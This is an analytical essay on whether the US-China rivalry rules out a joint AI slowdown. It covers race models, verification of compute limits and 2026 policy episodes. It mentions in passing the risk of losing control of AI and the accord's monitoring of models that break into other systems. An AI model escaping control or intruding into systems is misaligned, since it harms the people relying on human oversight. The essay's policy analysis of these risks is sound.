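Chinese and American leaders each decide how fast to develop AI partly by watching the other country, but estimates of what the United States would lose by slowing usually treat China's behaviour as fixed. If each country speeds up because it fears the other, the fear of an authoritarian lead could itself make loss of control over AI more likely. The rivalry argument's fifth claim, that no reliable joint slowdown is available, depends on whether the two governments can stop frightening each other into going faster.

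### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of such a race. The model is about teams of developers, but the reasoning also applies to countries.

Each team has some ability to build AI, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The safety level is also the chance that the team's AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The chance of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level.

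A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity", or how much the team minds the rival winning. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, which is roughly the view of an American who thinks permanent CCP rule would be as bad as extinction.

Suppose two teams know each other's ability and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader wants to be as careful as it can without being overtaken, so it has to consider the follower's choices.

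1. If the follower lets the leader win, the leader's AI works with probability s, and the follower then gets 1 − e. Its expected payoff is s(1 − e).
2. To overtake, the follower has to make up the gap by being less careful than the leader. Its safety level must be just under s − Δ. Since it then wins, its expected payoff is also about s − Δ.
3. The follower has no reason to overtake if s − Δ is no more than s(1 − e). Rearranging gives s ≤ Δ/e.

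The leader can therefore choose a safety level of:

s = Δ ÷ e

If the lead is larger than the enmity, the leader can be completely safe, with s at its maximum of 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula and cap.

| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 40% |

Both sides of the debate can use these numbers. Supporters of the rivalry argument can point out that doubling the lead cuts the chance of disaster from 70 to 40 per cent. Anthropic has argued similarly that a close race pressures American companies to skip tests. Critics can answer that halving the enmity cuts the chance of disaster by the same amount, and that speeches about a struggle for the future of the world increase enmity.

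### Whose fear counts

Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, which obscures whose enmity matters. In the steps above, e appears only in the follower's payoff. So while the United States leads, the amount of safety it can maintain in the model depends on how much Chinese leaders dread an American victory, not on how much Americans dread a Chinese one.

American fear still matters indirectly, because it influences what Washington says and does, which affects what Beijing expects from an American victory. Amodei's hope for an "eternal 1991", in which democracies permanently keep the upper hand, gives the CCP good reason to rate its own enmity close to 1. A believable promise to share the benefits of AI and leave China's government alone would lower that enmity. Many Americans would find that promise hard to make, since it means accepting continued CCP rule in China.

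In the model, Amodei's rule that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead holds if the rival would risk anything to avoid losing. This corresponds to an enmity of 1, where the leader's safety level equals its lead. The rule is too strict when enmity is lower. At an enmity of 0.5, a leader that is 0.3 ahead can adopt a safety level of 0.6, because the follower also takes precautions (at a level of 0.3) instead of risking everything to overtake. Both teams then go more slowly than they could, even without an agreement.

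More competitors make the race more dangerous. If abilities vary randomly between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, the gap between two teams averages a third, and the chance of disaster averages 67 per cent. With five teams, the average gap between the best two shrinks to a sixth, and the average chance of disaster rises to 83 per cent.

The leading American company's closest competitor is another American company. American companies presumably mind each other's success much less than Beijing minds theirs, but the gaps between them are much smaller. If one leads another by 0.05 and the enmity is 0.1, the formula allows a safety level of only 0.5. A lead of 0.6 over a completely hostile China would allow 0.6. With these numbers, an agreement among American companies would improve safety a great deal, while extending the American lead over China would not improve it at all.

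### What the model leaves out

In the model, each team's ability is independent of the others', so no team copies another. In reality, Chinese companies distil American AI models, and an American company that races ahead also speeds up its followers. The teams in the model also choose their safety level only once. They can't do safety research that helps later, watch each other and respond, sign an agreement or punish cheating.

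A reader commenting on *ai arms race* on the forum LessWrong suggested adding a government regulator. The reader also pointed out that developers already have some incentive to be safe, because an unsafe system may not work well in the real world. If so, some precautions do not slow development.

The model leaves out any effect that the lead and the enmity have on each other, which is its most serious omission for the rivalry argument. A larger American lead could easily frighten Beijing more. Suppose the lead doubles from 0.3 to 0.6, and China's enmity doubles from 0.5 to 1 as a result. The safety level stays at 0.6, so the United States gains no safety from its extra lead.

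### Whether talk of a race creates one

In their 2018 paper *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge treated an AI race and talk of one as separate dangers. A race encourages developers to cut corners on safety and raises the risk of conflict. Talk of a race can do harm even if there isn't one, because a government that believes it is in a race sees less reason to cooperate and more reason to hurry. In 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that there was little evidence that China was racing the United States to superintelligence, and that acting as if it were could start such a race.

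Race talk has this effect only when it leads to action, and export controls are the clearest example. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a common view among American policymakers that whoever first reaches something like AGI will win by using it for strategic gain. It traces the controls partly to the idea that governments can manage AI by restricting compute, and to the gradual choice of China as the main target. Chinese officials who see the United States cutting off their chips for this reason have grounds to conclude that they are in a race, even if they didn't think so before.

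Something similar happened with nuclear missiles. In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. By late 1961 American intelligence agencies had found that the United States was ahead, but it still went on to deploy about 1,000 Minuteman missiles. By 1972 the Soviet Union had more land-based long-range missiles than the United States. The mistaken belief was only one of many causes of the build-up.

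American controls on AI chips cannot have created China's ambition to lead in AI, because China published its plan to become the world's main centre of AI innovation in 2017, five years before the United States imposed broad controls. It is plausible that American policy made China hurry or turn to more dangerous goals, but this is hard to test because nobody can observe how China would have behaved without the controls.

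Keeping quiet would also be risky. If China were secretly racing to superintelligence, an American government that avoided the subject to prevent a self-fulfilling prophecy would be badly prepared. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument implies that politicians should have good evidence about China's aims before they say that it is racing.

### What Beijing is aiming for

Most public evidence suggests that the Chinese government mainly wants to put AI to use. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 called for the rate at which people and companies use AI devices and agents to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Meeting these targets doesn't require the world's best model. The plan fits Kyle Chan's testimony to Congress that Chinese policymakers care more about the use of AI than about AGI.

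Chinese companies also spend far less on AI than American ones. This is weaker evidence of China's aims than it looks, because a country that badly wanted superintelligence but couldn't buy enough chips would also spend less.

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has described AGI as his company's goal, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, presented a path to "artificial superintelligence". The Chinese government could stop these companies if it objected. It could also change its own priorities quickly now that AI is speeding up AI research, and a secret state programme would not appear in published plans. But such a programme would need a large share of China's scarce chips, and the companies that lost them would notice.

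The Chinese government most likely wants AI to be widely adopted and Chinese companies to stay close behind the frontier. That is less alarming than a race to superintelligence, but a country that follows closely can still take the lead if the country in front stops for long enough. It also means China would give up less in a joint slowdown, because a limit on training more capable models would barely interfere with using existing ones in factories, hospitals and government offices.

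### How the American debate looks from Beijing

Chinese experts told Global Times that both American camps want to contain China, and both camps' plans would keep China behind. Opponents of a slowdown want the United States to win. Supporters such as Amodei want the United States to slow down only as much as its lead allows, and want tighter chip controls to extend that lead. From Beijing, this looks like an arms control treaty in which the stronger side sets the limits and keeps its advantage. Chinese officials dismissed Amodei's proposal as a Cold War script.

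His worry about safety isn't necessarily a pretext, since his plan would also slow his own company. But China cannot tell from the plan whether he wants to make AI safe or to keep China second, because the same policy would serve both aims.

Chinese officials describe their position as a concern for safety and for a fair say. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that at the White House in September 2026, Xi called for safeguards to keep AI "under human control" while Trump resisted curbs. Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

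Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, wrote that China should take full part in discussions of AI rules and that more countries should have a voice. It argued that everyone would bear the consequences if AI endangered public safety or deepfakes destroyed trust. China also has a selfish reason to take this position, because the country that is behind gains most from rules that slow the leader.

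### Why a large lead could look like a closing window

A very large American lead could be dangerous even if the United States had no plans to exploit it. If Chinese leaders thought the United States would soon be able to disarm or coerce them, they would expect their position to get worse every month, and they might act while they still could. An American promise not to exploit the lead would be hard to believe, because a future president with overwhelming power could break it.

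Chinese leaders could respond by stealing American models, launching cyberattacks on data centres, or moving against Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states would sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance before it could succeed. Schmidt, who had opposed the 2023 pause, now also warned against trying to leave China too far behind.

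The danger would be greatest in the 2028 scenario that Anthropic considers better, in which American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. The danger is still speculative, because countries seldom start a war just because a rival is getting stronger. The Soviet Union responded to the American nuclear monopoly by building its own bomb. Chinese leaders who expect AI to be an ordinary useful technology would also not think they were running out of time to act.

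If an American official seeking a joint slowdown convinces Beijing that superintelligence is near and dangerous, Beijing has a reason to slow down but also a much stronger reason to fear an American lead.

### Giving each side a reason to join

A small extension of the race model, with invented numbers, shows why a deal can appeal to one side and not the other. Suppose that without a deal, the winner's AI has a 50 per cent chance of being safe, and China has a 30 per cent chance of finishing first by taking risks. With a deal, both countries go slowly enough to raise the chance of safety to 90 per cent. Enmity is 1 on both sides, so each country benefits only if it finishes first and its AI is safe.

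| Arrangement | China's chance of finishing first | China's payoff | American payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 30% | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Deal that locks in the American lead | 10% | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| Deal that keeps China's chances as they were | 30% | 0.27 | 0.63 |
| No deal, and the United States holds back Chinese AI | 5% | 0.025 | 0.475 |

China would reject the deal that locks in the American lead, because it gets 0.09 from that deal and 0.15 from racing. It would accept the deal that preserves its chances of winning. The United States would get less from the second deal than from locking in its lead, but still far more than from racing. Two countries that fear each other's victory as much as a disaster can therefore both gain from slowing down, provided the terms don't settle who wins.

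Lower enmity would also help. If China's enmity were 0.5, even the deal that locks in the American lead would be worth 0.495 to China, compared with 0.325 for racing. China would find an American victory tolerable enough to accept second place in exchange for a much lower risk of disaster.

The last row of the table corresponds to a proposal by the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein. *How to Make an AI Deal With China: Trade Throttling for Pacing* (Salib 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal on pacing that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should be ready to threaten "throttling" to bring China to a mutual agreement. The subtitle presents throttling as something to trade away. The threat could work because, if refusing a deal leaves China with 0.025, even 0.09 is an improvement, and a fairer deal is a much larger one.

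The obvious way to hold back Chinese AI is to restrict its compute, but the United States already restricts chips, so it can only threaten to tighten the controls or offer to relax them. Smuggling and Chinese chip production weaken that threat. A threat to cripple China's AI industry could also make Beijing more hostile and lead it to think it has less time to act, which would push it towards sabotage instead of negotiation.

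American supporters of a slowdown also want to use chip controls for two conflicting purposes. Amodei wants the controls to protect the American lead while the United States slows down. The other purpose is to get China to slow down in exchange for relaxing them, but if China then cheated, the United States would have lost that protection. A deal would have to relax the controls in stages, each only after proof that China had kept its side.

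Washington could also trade away its controls on chip exports, a path that Rhodium Group considers. If an American president lets China buy advanced chips in return for buying American farm goods, the United States will have much less to offer when it wants limits on AI.

### Limits that inspectors can check

Even a deal that both sides like gives each a reason to cheat. In the example, China gets 0.27 from the fairer deal, but would get 0.5 by secretly racing and finishing first. If inspectors catch the cheating and the deal collapses, China is back at 0.15. Cheating leaves China worse off on average once the chance of being caught is above about two-thirds, so a verification system has to be good but doesn't have to be perfect.

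Inspectors can count chips, though not ideas. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, manages about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. If an agreement limited each training run to 10²⁷ operations, a run at that limit would take about 320,000 H100s for 90 days. It would use some 450 megawatts of electricity, as much as a medium-sized power station produces. Satellites can find a site like that from its buildings, power lines and cooling equipment.

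A cheat could spread the same run over three years, which would require only about 26,000 chips and 37 megawatts. A site that size is much easier to hide among ordinary data centres. In a fast race this would be pointless, because the model would be obsolete by the time it was finished. Under a slowdown the model might still be useful, so a slower agreed pace gives inspectors more reason to worry about small hidden sites. Researchers also keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation, so the limit would have to fall over time.

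Sampling works well for chips that inspectors know about. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes a system in which chips occasionally store a snapshot of the model they are training. Inspectors take a random sample of chips and compare the snapshots with the developer's records. If a forbidden run uses 20,000 registered chips and inspectors check 1 in every 2,000, the chance that they check none of the run's chips is less than 1 in 20,000.

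Unregistered chips are the main difficulty in verifying a treaty. Chinese buyers have smuggled in a large but unknown number, and export controls give these buyers a strong reason not to disclose them. The controls that protect the American lead therefore also make verification harder. An agreement could allow Chinese companies to keep smuggled chips if they registered them, although American prosecutors and the companies that obeyed the law would dislike this.

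Counting chips may not be enough now that AI does more of the research. Progress increasingly comes from many small experiments instead of one enormous training run, and the same chips can switch from serving customers to running experiments within a day. To enforce a limit on self-improving AI, inspectors would need to know what the chips were doing, and both governments would worry that inspectors would steal secrets.

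Openness has another drawback in the race model, where it can make disaster more likely. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and abilities between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster averages 50 per cent if neither team knows its own or the other's ability, and 67 per cent if both know everything. A leader that learns its rival is close behind will cut its precautions. Armstrong and colleagues also admit that secrecy makes it harder to build trust and reach agreements. Ideally, inspectors should therefore be able to confirm that a country is within the limit and learn little else.

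Arms control offers a precedent for verifying a joint slowdown. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked what came out of the gate, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The inspectors didn't need to see the manufacturing process. AI models are harder to check this way because they can be sent out over a network, but the United States and China are much less hostile to each other than the United States and the Soviet Union were, and they trade far more.

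### What happens when somebody cheats

The same treaty shows how slow a response can be. The United States publicly accused Russia of breaking it in 2014, Russia denied this, and the United States withdrew in 2019, a delay that would be far too long for an agreement to slow AI.

Suppose the United States and China agree to advance at half speed, and one secretly continues at full speed. The cheating country gains half a month for every month it goes undetected, or three months after half a year. If China were caught cheating at that point, it would still be behind, because American models started six to nine months ahead, and the United States could return to full speed and restore its lead. If the United States were caught instead, it would be 9 to 12 months ahead, and China has too little compute to make up the difference.

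China therefore has more to fear from undetected cheating than the United States does. American politicians usually ask whether they could trust China to keep an agreement, but Chinese officials have at least as much reason to ask this about the United States, where a new president may not want to keep a predecessor's promise. The balance of risk changes if AI begins to improve itself so quickly that a three-month lead is decisive, so an agreement would be much safer if the two countries signed it before then.

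A threat to abandon the whole agreement is a poor deterrent to small violations, because it isn't credible. Governments could instead agree in advance on responses proportionate to each violation, such as more inspections after an unexplained delay, a suspension of chip sales after a refused inspection, and a return to full-speed development only after a forbidden training run. Each side would then know the penalty for a small violation.

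### The talks of 2026

The US and Chinese governments have started to talk about AI, but not yet about limits on it. *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (秦, 2026) reported in September that, according to China's Commerce Ministry, officials had held a first dialogue on AI during the eighth round of trade talks. In *AI Safety*, a commentary for the Center for European Policy Analysis, Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026) predicted that the summit that followed would produce little agreement.

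Trump and Xi met at the White House on September 24 and agreed on a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had said what kind of incident would count or what each side would have to report. The channel has a similar purpose to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, which helped prevent accidents but did not limit either side's weapons.

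*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official accounts, which differ slightly. The White House called the new forum the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026". China's State Council called it the AI Dialogue and said the exchange would be "in November". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the summit brought no major breakthroughs, but analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

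Yuyuan Tantian reported that Chinese negotiators had run out of time in September and left the details for November. It wanted the two sides to agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what would happen to a government that failed to report. That last item would address cheating, but only on reporting. Yuyuan Tantian also said that cooperation looked more likely than it had a few months earlier. It quoted the California state senator Jerry McNerney, who suggested that California could try out arrangements with China while the federal government moved slowly.

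The American aims were similar but less specific. In a speech on November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the countries to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and "for keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". He wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

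On November 16, three days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, the United States tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump said after the meeting that both leaders favoured some minimum of guardrails but had not discussed what that meant. The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulation of AI. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), George Chen, a consultant at the Asia Group, said that progress was much easier on farm trade than on AI or chips.

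Bessent later said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than the November 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But a week after Bessent's remarks, neither side had explained how the new agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). A promise to involve humans is also nearly impossible to check from outside, and judging by the 20-second reviews of Lavender's targets, it might require little.

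It is unclear whether the promised November round of the dialogue took place. In October, a reporter asked China's Foreign Ministry for a date and whether senior officials would attend, and the ministry referred the question to another department, according to 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. Trump and Xi later talked about AI in Shenzhen, at a meeting that Bessent had said would advance the dialogue. But five days later, on November 24, a caption in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article on the Chinese news site Caixin (财新网), still described the next round as planned for that month.

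Gilad Abiri proposed in Caixin that the United States and China next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Shared release rules would slow both countries a little, and they would be easier to check than limits on secret research because releases are public. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami.

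## How the argument has been used in AI policy

American officials and companies have cited China in decisions about research budgets, chip sales, safety tests and state laws, but few of these decisions were about slowing AI. Some people use the rivalry argument against any slowing, saying that every lost month helps China. Others use it against a particular rule, so they have to show that the rule would shrink the American lead enough to matter. The argument can also support rules that keep American technology from reaching China, such as export controls and security requirements.

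### The commission that wanted chip controls

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Eric Schmidt chaired, delivered its final report in March 2021. Schmidt and his deputy, the former defence official Robert Work, called China's domestic use of AI "a chilling precedent" for anyone who values individual liberty. They saw this as a reason for the government to do more. The commissioners asked Congress to double civilian spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, and to keep American chip technology at least two generations ahead of China's. They also wanted the Netherlands and Japan to help deny China the machines that make advanced chips.

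The US government followed much of the commission's advice about chips. In July 2022, Congress approved about $52 billion for the American chip industry. That October, the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and the Dutch and Japanese governments agreed to similar limits the next year. Research spending stayed far below the commission's target.

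The commissioners did use the rivalry argument against one limit on AI, a global ban on autonomous weapons. They opposed the ban partly because they expected Russia and China to break any promise not to build such weapons. This was an early form of the claim that countries have no reliable way to restrain AI jointly, though it concerned weapons rather than the training of more capable models.

### California's safety bill

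In 2024, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator in California, proposed safety duties for companies that spent more than $100 million training a model. His bill, SB 1047, would have required them to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and hire outside auditors from 2026. The state could have sued a company whose negligence led to mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage.

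OpenAI publicly opposed the bill in August, less than a month after Sam Altman's article about democratic and authoritarian AI. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener that the federal government should regulate frontier models because of AI's implications for American "competitiveness and national security." This objection would not have applied to a federal law with the same terms.

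Some of Wiener's supporters also worried about foreign adversaries. Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defence, backed the bill because it would make companies protect their models from theft. Elon Musk said that California should probably pass it, and Anthropic wrote that the benefits of the amended version likely outweighed its costs.

California's legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He did not mention China in his veto message. He objected that the bill covered only the largest models, regardless of their use, and could give the public a "false sense of security" about smaller ones. Exactly a year later, he signed the milder SB 53. The fear of an authoritarian lead was at most a supporting argument in California, where opponents talked far more about start-ups, open-source software and the state's economy.

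### Vance in Paris and the AI Action Plan

The rivalry became much more prominent after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. He immediately revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers to tell the government about safety tests of their most powerful models.

In February, Vice-President JD Vance told an international AI summit in Paris that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". He said that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also warned that authoritarian governments were using AI for surveillance and propaganda, and that countries that bought their cheap technology were chaining themselves to "an authoritarian master".

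In his speech, Vance asked Europeans to loosen their rules on American technology companies and asked every country to avoid Chinese suppliers. A government could easily agree to the second request and still keep its safety rules. About 60 countries, including China, signed the summit's declaration on inclusive and safe AI, while the United States and Britain refused. China gave up little by signing, because the declaration was not binding.

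The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025 under the title *Winning the Race*. Its authors wrote that whoever had the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards and gain economic and military benefits, which is the second claim of the rivalry argument. They drew more than 90 recommendations from it, and these pointed in several directions:

- Federal agencies should remove rules that hold back AI, and should consider a state's AI laws before giving it money.
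- The government should tighten export controls and explore ways to check where advanced chips are.
- CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, should examine Chinese models for CCP talking points.
- The government should fund research into how AI models work and how to control them.

Supporters of a slowdown also make the last recommendation. The Action Plan evidently did not assume that winning a race required ignoring safety research, but it did reject most new legal duties for developers.

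### The attempts to block state AI laws

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Ted Cruz, who led the effort in the Senate, said that America would beat China by out-innovating it, not by burdening developers with European-style regulation. Dario Amodei, who shares the fear of a Chinese lead, called a ten-year moratorium far too blunt. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. Opponents in both parties mostly wanted to protect children, consumers, artists and the powers of the states.

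The next day, Jianli Yang, a Chinese dissident who had spent five years in prison in China, drew a different conclusion from the same premise in The National Interest, an American foreign policy magazine. Yang accepted that the United States was in a race with China, that light regulation usually helps innovation, and that many state laws were too restrictive. But he wanted Congress to pass national AI standards and enforce them. He wrote that an atomic bomb is neutral until somebody uses it, whereas developers build assumptions into many AI models during training. He argued that people in other countries would adopt the models they trusted, and that American companies could earn that trust only through transparency and accountability.

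Yang gave no evidence that foreign customers reward well-regulated products. Many companies that have adopted Chinese open-weight models chose them because they were cheap and easy to customise, which suggests that trust matters less than he hoped. His argument is stronger for hospitals, banks and governments, which have more to lose from an unreliable supplier.

Trump tried again that November, writing on social media that the country needed one federal standard instead of 50 state regimes, or "China will easily catch us in the AI race". Republican leaders hoped to attach a ban on state rules to the annual defence bill but lacked the votes. On December 11, Trump signed an executive order instead. It created a team of government lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold broadband money from states with laws the administration considered too burdensome.

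An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration still needed Congress. In 2026, the White House proposed a national framework that would override state AI laws without creating a new regulator. The framework was still a proposal in July, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in a database of AI policies.

The best argument for overriding state laws is that 50 sets of rules cost more to follow than one. Chinese companies answer mainly to one national government, so a patchwork of state laws could put American companies at a disadvantage even if each law was reasonable. This is a good reason to replace state laws with a federal law of similar strength, but not to override them without a replacement, as the 2025 moratorium would have done. Scott Alexander estimates that rules like California's SB 53 would shorten the American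 lead by only days, which makes it hard to believe that China would "easily" catch up because of them.

### How Washington answered the calls to slow down

Supporters of the rules in these disputes usually denied that the rules would slow AI much. In September 2026, Amodei, Altman and Musk explicitly asked for a slowdown, and their request became the clearest test of how American officials use the argument.

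In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already named a Chinese lead as the greatest AI danger facing the country, as Seth (2026) reported in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) quotes him going further days before Amodei's essay appeared, saying that if China pulled away in AI, "then nothing else would matter".

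Bessent did not apply this literally, which would have meant ruling out any safety measure that shortened the American lead by even a day. After the essay, he said that AI companies should be accountable for what they create, though the United States had to stay ahead, as Qi reported. He also told Congress that Chinese firms were distilling closed American models and that the United States needed more open-source AI of its own (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*). By November, as he prepared for talks in China, he predicted a growing need to engage in "new areas of risk management", according to prepared remarks quoted in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

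Trump's position hardened within a day. On Sunday, September 13, he told reporters that the United States could add guardrails, and that "we can do this and that", but he blamed "negative forces" for raising the subject (Duster, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). On Monday he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax and said that only China was happy about the "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026).

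*I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) describes how Trump argued that a slowdown would squander the lead over China and also complained that the AI scare was an attack on his legacy. These are separate arguments, and the second was perhaps the one he cared about more. If the danger is a hoax, any risk of helping China is enough to reject a slowdown, but if it is real, he needed to explain why losing some of the lead would be worse, and he did not.

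Johnson relied on China much more heavily. He told CNN on the Sunday that Congress could not impose a moratorium because "China will overlap us", according to *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race* (2026). In the same interview he extended the argument to regulation in general, saying that if Congress held an emergency session to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China". He wanted company leaders to meet members of Congress to work out the right balance, and *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead* (Phifer, 2026) reports that he insisted it had to be "done right". Two days later he said that AI companies could regulate themselves.

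Johnson's warning might be right about a long moratorium, which could use up the whole American lead in model ability. But Johnson did not distinguish a moratorium from other safety rules. Congress could instead have required AI companies to let outside evaluators work inside them, as Amodei had just promised to do voluntarily. Evaluators who check safety records take up some staff time, but it is hard to see how they could erase a lead of six to nine months.

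White House adviser David Sacks told Altman and Amodei to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models frightened them. "I support your decision to be responsible", he wrote, while accusing them of pretending to need anyone's permission and of worrying about lawsuits over cyberattacks. Someone who believed that slower American development would hand the future to the CCP should not have encouraged the leading companies to slow down. Sacks was objecting to government involvement, and he did not need the rivalry argument to do so.

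Amy Kremer, a Republican National Committee member who chairs the campaign group Humans First, disagreed with the White House. She wanted guardrails to protect children, workers and national security "while making sure China doesn't win the AI race", and assumed that the country could do both.

Elliot Leavy made a fuller case against slowing. In *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026), he describes two ways to win: reaching superintelligence first, or creating the open-weight model that everybody else builds on. He thinks Amodei's plan threatens both. Pacing would delay superintelligence. The plan would also require inspections, tests before release and an owner who can withdraw a faulty model, which would be nearly impossible for open-weight models because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Leavy writes that China already leads in open-weight models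 and that people downloaded Qwen three billion times in six months.

His point about open-weight models is a serious objection to one part of the plan. Policymakers could answer it by exempting models well below the frontier, since a popular model has to be useful and cheap but doesn't have to be the most powerful. This exemption would not help if the most popular open-weight models were also among the most dangerous.

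People who wanted a slowdown also considered China. Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal was what to do if China did not slow down too. Altman wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness" and asked for the government's help with international coordination. Two years earlier, he had helped to popularise the idea of a choice between democratic and authoritarian AI.

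### The White House accord of September 29

Just over two weeks after his essay, Amodei signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump and the leaders of five other companies: Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Musk. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control they agreed on.

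1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. It looks for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and for models that break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

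The accord is voluntary and does not limit how fast anyone develops AI. Trump called it "morally binding". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies had already taken or promised some of its measures. The signatories wrote that it might eventually make sense to turn the steps into law. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

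On the same day, Trump described AI as a race with China that had no second place, and said he would never stifle the technology because "we're leading by a lot". He had agreed the previous week to exchange information with Xi Jinping about AI incidents, but told reporters, "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading."

Trump treated the lead as evidence that the current approach was working and didn't need to change. This reverses the usual argument, since a country with a large lead can more safely slow down, and someone who thinks the lead is small has a much better reason to refuse. His view can be a sensible one about competition, but it doesn't address the fear that the leading country will lose control of its own AI.

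The agreement did not prevent companies from slowing themselves. OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model the day before because of safety concerns, and Altman told CNBC that "we are pacing our progress", which sometimes meant not training a model. Two weeks earlier, Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecoms analyst, had predicted that no company would slow down because each wanted only its competitors to do so. OpenAI's decision is a small counterexample, because holding back one model for a time is much less than slowing the whole company.

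### From the accord to the December deadlines

Trump next created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work with the companies. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reported the announcement on October 4. The task force's stated purpose was to "ensure US lead in AI", according to the headline of Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026). But it also had 120 days to report on AI risks and government oversight, according to The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight* (2026), so its report is due around the start of February 2027. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force.

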